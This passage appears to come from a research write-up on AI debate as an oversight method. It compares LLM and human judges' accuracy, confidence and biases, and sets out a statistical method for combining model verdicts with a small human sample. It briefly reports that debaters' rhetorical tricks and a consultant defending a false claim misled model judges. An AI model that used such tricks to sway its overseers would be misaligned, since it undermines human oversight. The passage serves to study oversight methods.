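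The models' confidence was also a poor proxy for that of human judges, who were underconfident after debates, while the models were overconfident. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet was more than 98% confident both times.

On questions about public facts, models can differ from people even in the direction of the effect. Carro and colleagues asked judges the same question before and after a debate:

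| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, which would explain why they started so far ahead of people and had little to gain. Newer models know even more, so they are even worse substitutes for uninformed people. A very weak model may know less, but it may also fail to follow the arguments, as Gemma apparently did.

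Carro and colleagues tried to make models less knowledgeable by telling them to hold a true or false belief about each topic. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy before debate to 52%, much closer to the human level, but that average combined 91% accuracy under the true belief with 13% under the false one. Debate widened the gap, to 93% and 8%. Claude seems to have been playing an assigned role, whereas many human judges who started with the wrong answer changed their minds.

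Role-playing caused a different problem in the COVID-19 debate study. Carro and colleagues note that models given personal profiles to imitate people with particular views were more accurate judges than the people. Even so, one pattern in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* fits the human results. A consultant defending a false claim badly misled both GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and debate partly protected them, especially the smaller model.

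Collecting many verdicts from one model is more like asking one person many times than asking many people once. Khan and colleagues raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by four points by taking a majority vote of several verdicts on each debate, but using more than three votes didn't help further. Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from expanding panels from three judges to seven.

Using models to choose the material creates another gap between model and human results. Liu and colleagues kept only detective-story debates whose rhetorical tricks swayed at least one of six models and pushed none the other way. The tricks in the final set shifted the models' verdicts by an average of about 23 percentage points in two of the four stories, and people's verdicts by 8.6 points across all four. The models' figure was bound to be high because the researchers had selected the debates for their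 effect on those models. Screening was a sensible way to find promising tricks, but measuring their effect on people required the human experiment.

### When a model is the right judge

Some real oversight will have no human judge. AI companies already use models to rate other models' answers during training because people are too slow and expensive to rate them all. In a study of that process, an LLM judge is the right participant, not a stand-in for a human. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is such a study, so its lack of human judges is not a weakness.

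Models also make some experiments cleaner, because they don't remember earlier debates. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most models favoured whichever answer came first, and that models could also prefer longer answers. Khan and colleagues had their models judge every debate in both orders, which reveals any bias towards the first answer.

People may have a similar bias, but it is harder to measure. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so the difference could have come from the stories.

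On some tasks, models agree with people as closely as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human annotators on 1,994 items and put 27 of the LLM judges in its top group. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models matched human agreement when rating debate speeches, although strong models tended to give lower scores than people.

These results are encouraging, but agreement on one task doesn't guarantee agreement on another. One of the models that *Judge's Verdict* described as human-like was gpt-oss-20B, the judge that invented a special case for zero. A model that stands in for people also has to make the same mistakes. If a misleading argument fools people but not the model, testing with the model will make the protocol look safer than it is.

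### Combining models with a small human sample

In most studies, LLM judges are best used to prepare the experiment for human judges. The team can use them to test and revise its instructions and debaters until the debates work, then generate new debates for the main experiment. The LLM judges all of the new debates, and people judge a random sample. The difference between their judgments on that sample shows how far to trust the LLM on the rest.

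Survey researchers have a similar approach, the "mixed subjects design", which *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) lists among its references. Simply adding the model's verdicts to the human ones would be a mistake. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, warn that treating predictions as real observations produces too many false positives. They use this estimate instead:

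corrected accuracy = *H* + *λ*(*M*₁ − *M*₂)

- *H* is people's accuracy on the debates they judged.
- *M*₁ is the model's accuracy on the debates that only the model judged.
- *M*₂ is the model's accuracy on the debates that people also judged.
- *λ* is the weight given to the model. At 0, the team ignores the model.

If the model did unusually well on the shared debates, those debates were probably easy, so the formula lowers the human estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes a related approach, using a small human-labelled set to measure how often an LLM judge makes each kind of error.

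The best value of *λ* depends on how closely the model's results follow people's. When the model judges many more debates than people do, the human sample can shrink by a fraction of about *r*², where *r* is the correlation between whether a person judges a debate correctly and whether the model does. With a correlation of 0.7, the team needs about half as many human judgements.

Correlations that high are unlikely in debate experiments. Suppose people are right about 88% of debates, and the model is right about 80% of the debates that people get right and half of those they get wrong. The model is then right about 76% overall. Khan and colleagues measured these overall accuracies of 88% and 76%. In this example, *r*² is only about 0.05. The best weight for the model is about 0.18, which reduces the human sample by only 5%. Giving the model full weight would double the number of human judgements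 needed.

Disagreement among human judges limits the savings further. If differences between debates explain only a tenth of the variation in whether judges are right, even a model that perfectly predicts the average human result for each debate can reduce the human sample by only a tenth. The sample can be much smaller only when people nearly always agree about a debate and the model can predict their verdicts.

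Models can save much more in the pilots. For the 26-judge study with experts at $150 an hour, using LLM judges for all the pilots would cut the cost of human judges from $261,000 to about $133,600. The team would still need a short human pilot, since testing with a model won't reveal whether people find a screen confusing or a transcript too dull to finish.

A small human sample can also be enough when the expected effect is large. That effect should be estimated from earlier human results, because tests with model judges can overstate it. If models will do the real overseeing, a small sample can also be enough for a rough check that people don't reach very different verdicts from the models.

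People need to judge every protocol in the comparison, even if the sample is small. In Khan and colleagues' results, human judges outscored model judges by 12 points in debate and 24 in consultancy. A team that measured this gap only in debate, then added 12 points to the model judges' scores for both protocols, would have estimated debate's advantage at 22 points, when it was 10 with human judges.

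The sample must also include the kind of judge being studied. A gap measured with generalists may not apply to physicists, who know more and may be more stubborn. Fifty half-hour judgements by physicists at $170 an hour would cost $4,250 before training and fees. If about 80% of the judgements were correct, the margin of error would be at least 11 percentage points either way. That would be enough to detect whether physicists behave very differently from generalists, but not to choose between two similar protocols.
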